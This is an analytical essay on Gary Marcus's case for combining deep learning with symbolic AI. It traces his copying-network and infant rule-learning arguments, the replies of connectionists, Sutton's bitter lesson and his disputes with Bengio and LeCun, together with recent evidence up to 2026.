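# Gary Marcus's case for combining deep learning with symbolic AI

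## Why Marcus thinks general rules require symbols

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and co-founder of two AI companies. Since the late 1990s he has argued that neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, will not become reliably intelligent by learning from examples alone. He thinks engineers must combine them with symbolic rules, structured knowledge and explicit reasoning.

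### Networks and symbols

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The input units hold the data, for instance the digits of a number. Each later unit multiplies the value of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes on the result. To train the network, a programmer shows it an input and compares its output with the correct one, and an algorithm, usually backpropagation, adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A network with one or more "hidden" layers of units between input and output is called a multilayer perceptron, and is the textbook example of deep learning. Everything the network learns is stored in its weights, and nobody writes rules into it.

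In symbolic AI, the older tradition, programmers write facts and rules in an explicit notation, and the machine reasons by operating on them. For example, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1971) kept an internal record of each toy block's location and properties, and drew inferences from it as the blocks moved.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, reduces the machinery of such programs to four parts, all familiar from school algebra. In y = x + 2, the letters x and y are *variables*, and particular numbers, such as 3, are *instances*. Setting x to 3 is a *binding*. Addition is an *operation* over the variables, and here it gives y = 5. Together the four make up what he calls symbol manipulation. Their great advantage is that they don't depend on past examples, so the formula works for 40,517 as well as for 3, even if nobody has tried 40,517 before.

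### The argument

Marcus's goal is what he calls robust AI, a system that reliably applies what it knows across many situations, including unfamiliar ones, roughly as an ordinary adult does. His argument for using symbols to build it has three premises.

1. Robust AI must apply general rules to cases unlike its training examples.
2. Ordinary neural networks do not do this reliably.
3. Symbol manipulation does, but has no adequate account of learning.

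So robust AI needs a hybrid system, one that joins the two.

The need for general rules is easiest to see in common sense. If a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape. People apply this rule to bottles of any size and colour, and to drinks they have never tasted. They also apply rules that depend only on form. Marcus (1998) points out in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that someone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", will infer "frum" without knowing what either word means.

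Marcus cites a network that added strings of ones correctly up to a total of six but failed from seven onward. A programmer would reject a loop that worked only for counts below seven. A rule such as y = x + 2 applies to every number, but nothing in the four parts explains how a machine would learn the rule.

Marcus mostly presents his conclusion as something weaker than a proof. He calls operations over variables the only *known* machinery that handles abstract knowledge reliably, which leaves open the possibility of an undiscovered alternative. He also concedes in a footnote that some successor might take over deep learning's part in the hybrid. Another footnote sets aside inductive logic programming, a purely symbolic way of learning rules, as outside his scope. He sets it aside a little too quickly, since a good symbolic learner would remove the need for a network. Most of the criticism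 has been of his premise about neural networks, and his main example for it is tiny.

### Copying four digits

A multilayer perceptron can be trained to reproduce its input using four examples: 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. Anyone who sees these examples guesses that the rule is "copy" and answers 1111 when given 1111. The network does well on new inputs such as 1110 and 0110, but when given 1111 it typically answers 1110.

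All four training examples end in 0, and the reason for the error lies in how the weights change:

weight change = learning rate × error × input

Suppose for simplicity that the input units connect directly to the output units, that the learning rate is 0.1, and that before training the last output unit gives 0.4 on the example 1010, where it should give 0. The error is −0.4. The first input unit is 1, so the weight from it to the last output unit changes by 0.1 × (−0.4) × 1 = −0.04. The last input unit is 0, so the weight from it changes by 0.1 × (−0.4) × 0 = 0. The last input unit is 0 in every other training example too, so training never changes the weights on its connections. Meanwhile, the last output unit's target is always 0, so it learns to stay off. When the network is given 1111, the last input unit turns on for the first time, but its weights are still untrained, and the last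 output unit stays off.

What the other three output units have learned about copying does not transfer to the fourth, because the error in the formula belongs to one output unit and no term refers to the others. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), calls this property training independence. Hidden layers complicate this, because all the output units then draw on the same hidden units. But each output unit must still learn separately how to use them, and in his simulations extra hidden layers and extra hidden units made no difference.

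Marcus also tried a variant that answers a possible objection, that the test was unfair because the last digit was never 1 in training. He added a fifth input unit that switched the task between copying the four digits and inverting them (1110 becomes 0001). He trained the network to invert all sixteen possible inputs, which gave it many examples with a final 1, but to copy only inputs that ended in 0. It still failed to copy 1111.

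The network extends its training data correctly, since the probability of a final 1 there is exactly zero. Marcus acknowledges this, and adds that the behaviour counts against a model only where people generalise freely, which they don't always do. In one experiment he cites, people seemed to generalise rather like the network. Researchers secretly altered the feedback that people received while pointing at targets with a computer mouse. The subjects corrected their aim near the places where they had received the feedback, and less and less further away.

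Marcus's most important caveat concerns architecture and encoding. If a single input unit receives the whole number as a quantity and connects to a single output unit, the network has only one weight to learn. Once training has brought that weight to 1.0, the network copies every number. But it can learn little else. It could never match names to telephone numbers, because there is no pattern to find. Even the four-digit network could copy perfectly if someone set its weights by hand, with a strong connection from each input unit to the matching output unit. Marcus therefore rejects the claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules. He argues instead that backpropagation does not find the necessary weights when each variable is encoded by several units and the training examples cover only one part of the range of possible inputs.

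This result is narrower than the claim that neural networks can't generalise, and it suggests a remedy. If a designer forced all four digit positions to share one set of weights, the network would copy the last digit as well as the first. Whether that network would count against Marcus's view or illustrate what he recommends depends on a distinction he draws throughout the book.

### *The Algebraic Mind*

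The book is mainly about human minds and only secondarily about AI. Marcus argues that a mind needs three things that the popular neural networks of the 1990s lacked.

The first is operations over variables, as in the copying example. The second is structured representations, in which parts combine into wholes that can themselves be parts, like folders inside folders or a clause inside a sentence. A flat pattern of active units has trouble representing such combinations. In an example from Marcus, units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. A network representing "Arthur and Victoria" then turns on all four units, and so does a network representing "Penny and Mike".

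The last requirement is a record for each individual person or thing, similar to a database entry, that tracks its properties as they change. A driver who usually parks in lot L but parked in lot E this morning can remember lot E after a single occurrence, even though the association with lot L has had far more training. Marcus thinks the brain must have stores that can be rewritten quickly, which he calls registers after their counterparts in a computer, and that slow adjustment of weights is unsuited to this.

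A network could meet all three requirements. The brain is presumably a network of some kind, and Marcus thinks it meets them. He therefore divides connectionists into two camps and opposes only the *eliminative* one, which offers networks that replace symbol manipulation. *Implementational* connectionists offer networks that carry it out, as a computer's transistors carry out a program.

The distinction is fair, but it makes Marcus's claim hard to test. If a network fails at a general rule, the failure supports him, and if it succeeds, he can examine it and conclude that it was implementing symbols all along. The claim has content only if we can tell whether a network implements symbols without relying on whether it succeeded. The same problem returned two decades later, when researchers found symbol-like mechanisms inside language models. It first led to open dispute over an experiment with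 babies.

### The infants

In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (*Science*, 1999), Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues tested whether children who cannot yet talk can learn an abstract pattern and recognise it in new material.

Each of 16 infants sat on a parent's lap and listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech made up of three-syllable "sentences". Half of the infants heard only sentences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". The others heard only ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The 16 different sentences played three times each. The 12 test trials that followed used new syllables. The test sentences "wo fe wo" and "de ko de" followed ABA, while "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko" followed ABB. In each trial, a light flashed beside the loudspeaker and a sentence repeated until the infant looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. Infants tend to look longer at what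 surprises them, so if they had extracted the pattern, they should look longer when a test sentence broke it.

Fifteen of the 16 infants did. They could not have relied on which syllable tends to follow which, because the test syllables were all new. But they might have picked up a sequence of sound features, because some training sentences had the same alternation of voiced and unvoiced consonants (such as "g" and "t") as the test sentences. A second experiment, with 16 infants, used new syllables to prevent this. In a third, also with 16, both patterns contained an immediate repetition (AAB and ABB), so infants could not tell them apart just by noticing a doubled syllable.

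| Patterns | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern | Mean looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Mean looking time, familiar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 9.0 s | 6.3 s |
| ABA and ABB, sound features controlled | 15 of 16 | 7.35 s | 5.6 s |
| AAB and ABB, sound features controlled | 16 of 16 | 8.5 s | 6.4 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. The team then gave the task to a simple recurrent network, a popular design by Jeffrey Elman that reads a sequence one word at a time and predicts the next. The network could not distinguish the consistent test sentences from the inconsistent ones. It failed for the same reason as with the four digits. Each new word used a new input unit, and nothing the network had learned about the old units carried over. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants have at least two learning devices, one that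 tracks statistics and another that manipulates variables, with rules like "the first item is the same as the third". They claimed no more than that about language. A few days later, Marcus (1999) wrote in a mailing-list post headed *science article* that infants of this age surely do not understand sentences and have not acquired syntax.

### The replies of 1999

The connectionists James McClelland and David Plaut, of Carnegie Mellon University, replied within months. They accepted that a network generalises only where new items overlap with old ones, but argued that the overlap can arise in the network's learned internal representations even if it is absent from the raw sounds. The training and test sentences might, for example, have shared patterns of loudness, which the experimenters had not checked. Or the infant's hearing might register whether a syllable is the same as the one before.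 AAB would then become "same, different" and ABB "different, same", and the infant could distinguish them through ordinary statistical learning.

The sameness suggestion is the best of these, but it poses a problem for both sides. A detector that can compare any two syllables, including ones it has never met, performs an operation over variables in Marcus's sense. The *Science* paper had already explained in a note that recognising a repetition requires storing one element and comparing the next with it, which most network models of language had no means of doing. But an auditory repetition detector is much less than a general capacity for algebra, and it is enough to account for the infant data.

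Mark Seidenberg and Elman built a network and trained it to detect sameness. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) describes how the network was first trained on 120 syllables, with one output unit learning to signal whether the current syllable matched the last. It was then trained to distinguish ABA from ABB sentences, with a target output of 0 for ABA and 1 for ABB. On new syllables, its output was 0.004 and 0.008 for the two ABA sentences, and 0.853 and 0.622 for the two ABB sentences.

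Marcus replied that they had hidden the rule, not removed it. The network's training signal came from an external teacher that followed a rule: for all syllables x and y, if x = y then output 1, else 0. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, called this a non sequitur. They wrote that explicit feedback does not turn a network into a rule, and that Marcus was stretching the word "rule" to cover whatever networks turned out to do. Marcus answered that the rule was in the teacher, which was part of the system, and that he had never said the network part contained one.

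Seidenberg and Elman seem to have the stronger logical argument, because the network sorts new syllables without the teaching signal once training is over. Alhama and Zuidema agree that a teaching signal that follows a symbolic rule does not make the network symbolic. But the model is a poor account of how the infants learned, because nobody told them whether they were right, and each of them heard only one of the two patterns.

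Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes followed the actual experiment more closely in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks* (1999). They added a layer to Elman's design and froze some of the weights during the test while the rest kept learning. They trained eight networks on the ABA pattern and eight on ABB, using the syllables the infants had heard. The networks' predictions were reliably more accurate for sentences that fit the training pattern (p = 0.0004 on one measure and 0.0002 on another).

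Marcus conceded that his team had misdescribed an earlier version of this model. He then objected that the result depended on how one scored the output, and that the model needed many passes over each test sentence and some outside device to do the freezing. His strongest objection was that he suspected the network was matching new syllables to old ones, "wo" to "ga" and "fe" to "ti", rather than extracting a pattern. If so, a network that had learned ABA and then heard "wo fe wo" should come to predict "wo" in third place, and so get "fe wo fe" wrong even though that sentence follows the rule. The simulation confirmed this. In May 1999 he left open what infants would do, but he and Shoba Bandi Rao later tested them, and Marcus reports that they looked longer at "fe wo wo", the sentence that breaks the rule. Unfortunately, the chapter gives no figures for this experiment, the only one in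 the dispute that tested opposite predictions from the two accounts.

### The later models

At least nine models of the infant task appeared in less than a year. Marcus found that only those with an operation that applied to every instance of a variable could reproduce the results. His clearest example is a pair of models by Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus. Their basic network failed, but it succeeded when they added a short-term store and a component that compared each new syllable with the stored ones.

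Other entries in Marcus's tally are less secure. Thomas Shultz's network gave one input unit to each position in the sentence and represented each syllable with a number. Marcus argued that such a network can copy values from input to output, which would make it an implementation of variables. Alhama and Zuidema cite a later analysis by Vilcu and Hadley that found the network did not do this. The network therefore no longer counts as a success for Marcus, but it is also weak evidence against him, because the same analysis found that it could not tell the patterns apart when the syllables changed and failed on numbers outside its training range. In 2002, Altmann presented a network that first learned to predict words in 10,000 artificial English-like sentences. It reproduced the infants' preference without frozen weights, though it still needed repeated passes over each test sentence.

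Alhama and Zuidema reviewed eleven network models and one symbolic model, and judged the question still open after twenty years. Part of the reason is that a difference in looking time shows only that infants can tell two patterns apart, which they might do without having fully learned either rule. Most of the modellers likewise required only that their models tell the patterns apart. A network could do this with a slight difference in error, and so reproduce the data without learning what Marcus thinks the infants learned.

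The symbolic account was also incomplete, because it stated the rule that infants might end up with but not how they would learn it. The one symbolic model in the review, by Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum, uses probability theory to choose among candidate rules. It can explain why a learner would prefer ABA to "any three syllables." Fewer sentences fit ABA, so each one that does is more probable if ABA is the rule. But Frank and Tenenbaum wrote the list of candidates themselves, and they included rules that require syllables to be the same.

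## The programme for hybrid systems with built-in knowledge

Anyone who designs a learning system has to build something into it, as Frank and Tenenbaum did with their list of rules. Marcus wants to build in far more than most AI researchers do. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he set out what he would include.

The book's recipe, as Marcus later quoted it, starts with systems that can represent time, space, causality, physical objects and people, and the basic ways objects and people interact. Designers then place these systems in an architecture that can take in any other kind of knowledge, and add reasoning that can handle uncertain and incomplete information. They connect all this to perception, movement and language, and use it to build models of the world. Learning comes last, in a system that learns from every available source, as a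 child does, and adds the results to what it already knows. In pure deep learning, by contrast, the network learns first, and its designers hope that an understanding of time, space and causality will result.

A year later, *The Next Decade in AI* turned the recipe into a research plan with four steps.

### A hybrid architecture

The first step is to combine neural networks, for learning, with symbol manipulation, for general rules. Marcus points out that such hybrids already worked in 2020. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, searched through a symbolic tree of possible moves and used neural networks to estimate how good each position was. The networks alone played worse. OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube used a network to move the fingers and a conventional algorithm to decide which face to turn. Marcus noticed that OpenAI's paper on the hand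 uses the word "neural" 13 times but never uses "hybrid" or "symbolic".

So finding out whether a system is a hybrid may take close examination. Marcus extends this to networks that nobody designed as hybrids, and proposes to search them for parts that act as variables, bindings and operations. He counts finding such parts in a successful network as a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, and finding none as a defeat for symbol manipulation. This partly answers the complaint that his claim can't fail, since the result now depends on what is inside the network. But he gives no rule for how closely a part must correspond to a variable, binding or operation to count.

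Marcus calls hybrids probably necessary for robust AI but "surely not sufficient". He likens the advice to build one to the advice to write a web browser in a general-purpose programming language, which is correct but not enough to produce a browser.

### Knowledge, and an unfamiliar kettle

A hybrid architecture contains no knowledge by itself, so Marcus wants to add a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. This knowledge should support reasoning about hypothetical events, for example, that New York State might choose another capital if Albany burned down. It must also include general statements that have exceptions, such as "mosquitoes carry malaria", which is worth knowing although only a small fraction of mosquitoes do.

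Machines will have to learn most of this, since there will always be new things to know. But they can't easily collect it from the web, because writers leave out what their readers already know. Marcus therefore wants machines to have innate priors for time, space and causality, which would narrow down the possibilities they have to consider. His best precedent is a digit-recognising network from deep learning itself, designed in 1989 by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. It applied the same feature detectors at every position in the image, so it didn't have to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each corner. The network was more accurate with this design, called convolution, than a simpler network without it. Marcus later debated how far beyond convolution designers should go with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

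His worked example is a tea kettle. In 2017 Davis, Marcus and Noah Frazier-Logue wrote a set of logical axioms about containers, none of which mentions kettles. Slightly simplified, they include these:

- The world consists of objects, which move through space over time.
- Distinct objects cannot overlap in space.
- A given quantity of liquid can fill a region of any shape, provided that the volume is right.
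- A closed container completely surrounds an internal cavity.

Suppose a robot comes across a kettle with its lid on and an odd, half-hidden spout. The water in the cavity has to move through space to get out. It cannot pass through the metal, because two things cannot occupy the same space, but it can change shape to fit through a narrow passage. If the metal and the lid surround the cavity everywhere except at the spout, the water can only leave through the spout. This reasoning does not depend on what the kettle looks like. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019), which had no such axioms, wrote in one attempt that the water could only come out of "the top half of the kettle".

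However, the example assumes that the robot can already see where the metal is, a task Marcus leaves to other machinery. People wrote the axioms by hand, and he knew of no system that could learn them.

### Reasoning, and *Romeo and Juliet*

Stored knowledge is of little use unless the machine can draw conclusions from it. A machine that can reason can infer that any person is mortal from the general truth that humans are mortal, instead of storing a separate entry for every person. Marcus's best example of machine reasoning comes from CYC, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. It now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025).

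CYC's engineers encoded the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* as a list of moments in the story and what was true at each, including what the characters knew and intended. CYC could then combine the plot with general knowledge, such as that a certain poison kills at once, or that a dead person does not have to marry anyone. A reader needs the second fact to understand why Juliet, whose parents want her to marry Paris, would pretend to be dead. Marcus thought the resulting inferences were on a completely different level from anything deep learning had produced by 2020.

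But CYC could not work from the text of the play. It had no vision and very little ability with ordinary language, so people first had to translate the play into logic. Marcus acknowledges that the project took thousands of person-years, that its payoff "has not been compelling", and that its commercial uses seemed modest. He still values it as proof that a machine with enough knowledge can reason subtly. Scientific American quotes a harsher judgement from the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who said that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea". People do break most everyday rules some of the time, which supports her view.

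One remedy would be to let a language model do the translating. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate into CYC's language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

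### Cognitive models

Besides general knowledge and reasoning, a machine needs a cognitive model to understand what is going on in front of it. This is a record of the particular things in a situation, which the machine updates as the situation changes. Marcus gives the example of a child left alone with a closed jar containing a cookie. Five minutes later, the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. A person can infer that the child opened the jar, took the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. The child must have taken the cookie before eating it, but may have closed the jar before or after eating it. To work this out, a machine would have to keep track of the child, the jar and the cookie, know how containers work, and reason about the order of events.

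CYC lacked a way to build such a model automatically from words or images. Marcus's "strongest, most central claim" is that AI will not be robust without something like it. He also cites a DeepMind network that learned to play the video game Breakout at a superhuman level with no explicit record of the ball or the paddle. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance fell drastically.

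Marcus's test for this step, which he first proposed in 2014, is whether a machine can watch a film that was not in its training data and explain why the characters did what they did, or why a line is funny. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that language models might get this right some of the time, but far less reliably than an ordinary viewer.

### From GPT-2 to Humanity's First Exam

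Marcus based much of his case in 2020 on probes of GPT-2, in which he gave it the beginning of a text and let it continue. In one, someone had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 wrote that the clothes were "at my mom's house". In another, two of six frogs on a log left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. When he asked what would happen to the water if its glass bottle broke, GPT-2 wrote in one attempt that the water would flow out and in another that it would roll.

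Marcus called GPT-2's intelligence "pointillistic" because it was right in many cases but unpredictably wrong in similar ones. In his view, GPT-2 modelled how people use words but not the things those words refer to. In an example about the location of some clothes, it could predict that a place name should come next, but it kept no record of where the clothes were. He thought more data would probably not fix this, and compared waiting for cognitive models to emerge from larger training sets to waiting for a miracle.

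The probes are now dated, and the best recent measure of whether the charge still holds comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every variant.

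Getting one question right and a nearly identical one wrong is what Marcus meant by "pointillistic", so his criticism still holds, but in a much weaker form. The fall to 86% is less striking than it looks, because a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones would be, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once.

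Marcus's explanation for the models' errors has held up less well than his claim that they fail on easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Marcus had written in 2020 that deep learning was good at representing what objects look like but weaker on how the physical world works. He could reply that a machine has to treat each mug as an individual to count the mugs without steam, and he had complained that vision systems took in scenes as wholes. But the dry-cleaning and frog problems were in plain text, where the best models now make few mistakes. Occasional failures on easy questions may still be too many for a hospital or a bank, but they aren't evidence that a model doesn't represent where the clothes are.

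### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), published in the same year as *Rebooting AI*. Rich Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He found a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing, which researchers overlook when they choose methods as if the amount of computation available were fixed.

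Sutton gives four cases in which programs with less built-in human knowledge did better. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning through self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering things. He says they should leave out, among other things, simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents, which is close to the list that *Rebooting AI* starts from.

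Sutton and Marcus agree on some points. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning, and Marcus counts search as the symbolic half of AlphaGo. Sutton also accepts convolution. His essay is therefore a strong objection to the built-in frameworks in Marcus's second step, but a much weaker one to operations over variables.

Marcus replied that Sutton's examples come from closed domains, such as games, object classification and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. Nobody could have trained by trial and error for the problem on Apollo 13, where engineers had to improvise an air filter before the astronauts ran out of air. Marcus wrote that in open-ended domains, the results of sheer computing power are "invariably too pointillistic and spotty to be reliable".

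Sutton told *Nature* in November 2025, in an article republished by *Scientific American*, that the lesson still applies and that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". He went further in a July 2026 talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that he described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as mere contents of this particular world, which an agent should discover for itself.

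Marcus's reply was reasonable in 2020, but it is much less convincing now. Everyday questions are about as open as any domain, and nobody gave the models in Humanity's First Exam hand-written axioms about mugs or frogs. External tools don't explain the scores either, because Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single-turn questions to measure the models themselves. Answering a short question with one right answer is still very different from solving a problem like Apollo 13's. Coding agents and machine-checked proofs in research mathematics come closer, and they don't support his reply either, although success is as clearly defined for a proof checker as it is in a game.

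Language models are mixed evidence for Sutton's view. In September 2025 he said that they use massive computation but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in Rogers 2026). This isn't what Marcus recommended either, because the knowledge came from text that people had written for other purposes, not from axioms. The models seem to have learned much of the common sense that Marcus says writers leave out.

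### The position in 2026

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, March 2026) restated the case for hybrids in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI. Marcus and Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, reject the view that "scaling is all you need". They call hybrids "likely necessary for progress", arguing that reliable answers about the world require models of it. They add, as Marcus did in 2020, that hybrids will not be enough on their own.

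The definition of a hybrid is now very broad. Belle and Marcus include Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests steps and a symbolic engine makes deductions, and systems in which a language model translates a problem into logic for a separate program to solve. The second design supplies the translator that CYC never had. They also include language models that run code. In a footnote, they mention the debate over whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver, and say they "gloss over the point". The question deserves more attention, because calling hybrids necessary means less as the definition broadens.

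Their evidence against scaling is also old for a 2026 paper. It includes a 2022 study of planning and two 2025 studies, by researchers at Apple and Salesforce, of models that have since been overtaken.

Belle and Marcus are more candid about the difficulties of their own approach. The field has no common framework, and a trained network may break a rule that a designer wrote into its training. They also leave open how much knowledge should come from experts and how much a system should learn, and allow that a machine might learn, partly or fully, even the high-level concepts that *Rebooting AI* had told designers to start with.

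## The disputes with Bengio and LeCun

Marcus's best-known public debates were with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. The debates were about how much an AI system should learn for itself, a question Belle and Marcus left open. LeCun and Bengio disagreed with Marcus about how much structure designers should build into a network before it learns, and about whether designers must supply symbol manipulation or a network can learn it.

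### How much to build in

Marcus debated LeCun on innate machinery at New York University in October 2017. Marcus wanted deep learning to draw on the study of the human mind, and LeCun was "not thrilled" with the idea, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). When Marcus published a critique of deep learning a few months later, LeCun said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

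But LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, is innate machinery. Marcus recalls in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that he praised it during the debate. *Deep Learning Structure and Innate Priors*, the Stanford AI Lab's account of a later debate between LeCun and the linguist Christopher Manning, also treats it as an innate prior.

When Bengio debated Marcus in Montreal in December 2019, he wanted to limit how much prior structure is built into a learning system. He accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of priors that would take more than a few bits of information to specify. Marcus replied that evolution had built in much more. More than 90% of the human genome is active in the development of the brain, and many genes are active only in particular areas, which gives the brain detailed structure before it learns. The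 genome works as a compressed set of rules for growing connections, so it doesn't have to list each one. A computer has far more room for priors than a genome does, so Marcus thought designers should ask which priors would best prepare a system to learn, rather than try to minimise their number.

This is a good answer to the worry about bits, although the 90% figure proves little by itself, since a gene can be active in the brain without encoding anything about objects or causes. A better reason to keep priors short is that a long list of assumptions about the world is more likely to contain a mistake.

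Counting lines of code also ignores what kind of structure is built in. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), Marcus pointed out that LeCun had since proposed an architecture with six modules. All six are built in, and one contains a hard-wired measure of the system's "discomfort". Marcus asked why someone who accepts so much innate structure would object to symbols. One possible answer is that LeCun's modules determine how a system processes information, while many of the priors Marcus wants are concepts, such as the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

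Bengio and Marcus also agreed on a good deal in the Montreal debate. Bengio had written that year that machine learning seemed weak at generalising beyond the training distribution, which was Marcus's complaint too. Marcus was sympathetic to Bengio's proposals for learning about causes from changes in the data and for dividing networks into modules, but doubted that they would be enough. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported common ground on hybrid systems, and differences over terminology and the history of the methods. The terminology mattered because Bengio talked about letting networks pass variables by name, a standard symbolic technique, yet Marcus later wrote that Bengio had explicitly denied in the same debate that symbol manipulation was needed.

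### What priors save

Marcus's best argument for priors is that they let a system learn from less data. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that people learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Models trained on a human-sized amount of text have much less impressive linguistic abilities. Babies seem to start with biases towards tracking objects and looking for causes, which may partly explain why they need less data.

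Built-in symbols can similarly reduce the amount of training data needed. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao combined a network that recognises objects in a scene with a symbolic procedure that answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Scientific American that a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that her hybrid needed a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples, it still reached 92%.

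However, helpful biases can come from training as well as from a designer. Griffiths and colleagues describe meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems until it can learn a new one from a few examples. Large language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt. So the evidence supports priors as a way to learn from less data. That is a weaker case than Marcus made in 2020, when he strongly suspected that frameworks for time, space and causality were a prerequisite for any serious progress towards robust AI.

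### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has also become a prominent critic of language models. He left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He is now the company's executive chairman and a professor at New York University. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he credited language models with excellent results in programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable. But he noted that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, while a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

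Some of LeCun's complaints about language models resemble Marcus's. In an interview with James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that there will always be questions unlike those in a language model's training, and that when asked one, a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". Marcus calls this "pointillistic" intelligence. Both think that scaling up current models will not be enough, and both want a system with an internal model of the world that it can use to reason and plan.

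Marcus wants that model to be something like a database, with a record for each person and object. LeCun instead wants a network to learn its own way of describing a situation in continuous numbers, leaving out whatever it cannot predict. His analogy is the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. In his design, one part of the network turns an observation into such a description, and another predicts the next description, given an action. To plan, the system searches for actions that lead to the goal state.

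LeCun's teenager example is about how much data a learner needs, and Marcus uses the same sort of argument to support innate priors. LeCun credits experience instead. He says infants learn about gravity at around eight to ten months, partly by throwing toys from their highchairs and watching them fall. Marcus would reply, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, that a child must be able to pick out objects before learning how they behave. Both could easily be right, since an infant might be born able to see a toy as an object and still have to learn that it falls.

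### Must designers supply the symbols?

Hinton was the most hostile of the three to symbols, and in 2015 compared them to the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once wrongly thought carried light. Bengio was more careful. After the Montreal debate, he bet that deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that humans may perform, but on a substrate very different from that of traditional symbolic AI. He expected it to have human limitations, such as handling only a few levels of recursion (a clause within a clause within a clause).

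In 2022, LeCun and Jacob Browning, a philosopher at New York University, wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. The remaining dispute was whether designers had to hard-code this ability. Browning and LeCun thought a network could learn it, much as people learn algebra, and regarded symbols as mainly a cultural invention for communicating and working together.

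They also had a technical objection. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. A conventional symbolic module works in discrete steps, so a small change often makes no difference and then suddenly makes a large one. The error signal cannot pass through such a module to train the network behind it. LeCun probably had this in mind when he called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, a remark that Scientific American quoted in 2025. The difficulty is real but not decisive. AlphaGo's designers combined a symbolic search with networks by training the networks separately, and Marcus replied that some symbolic systems can have differentiable parts.

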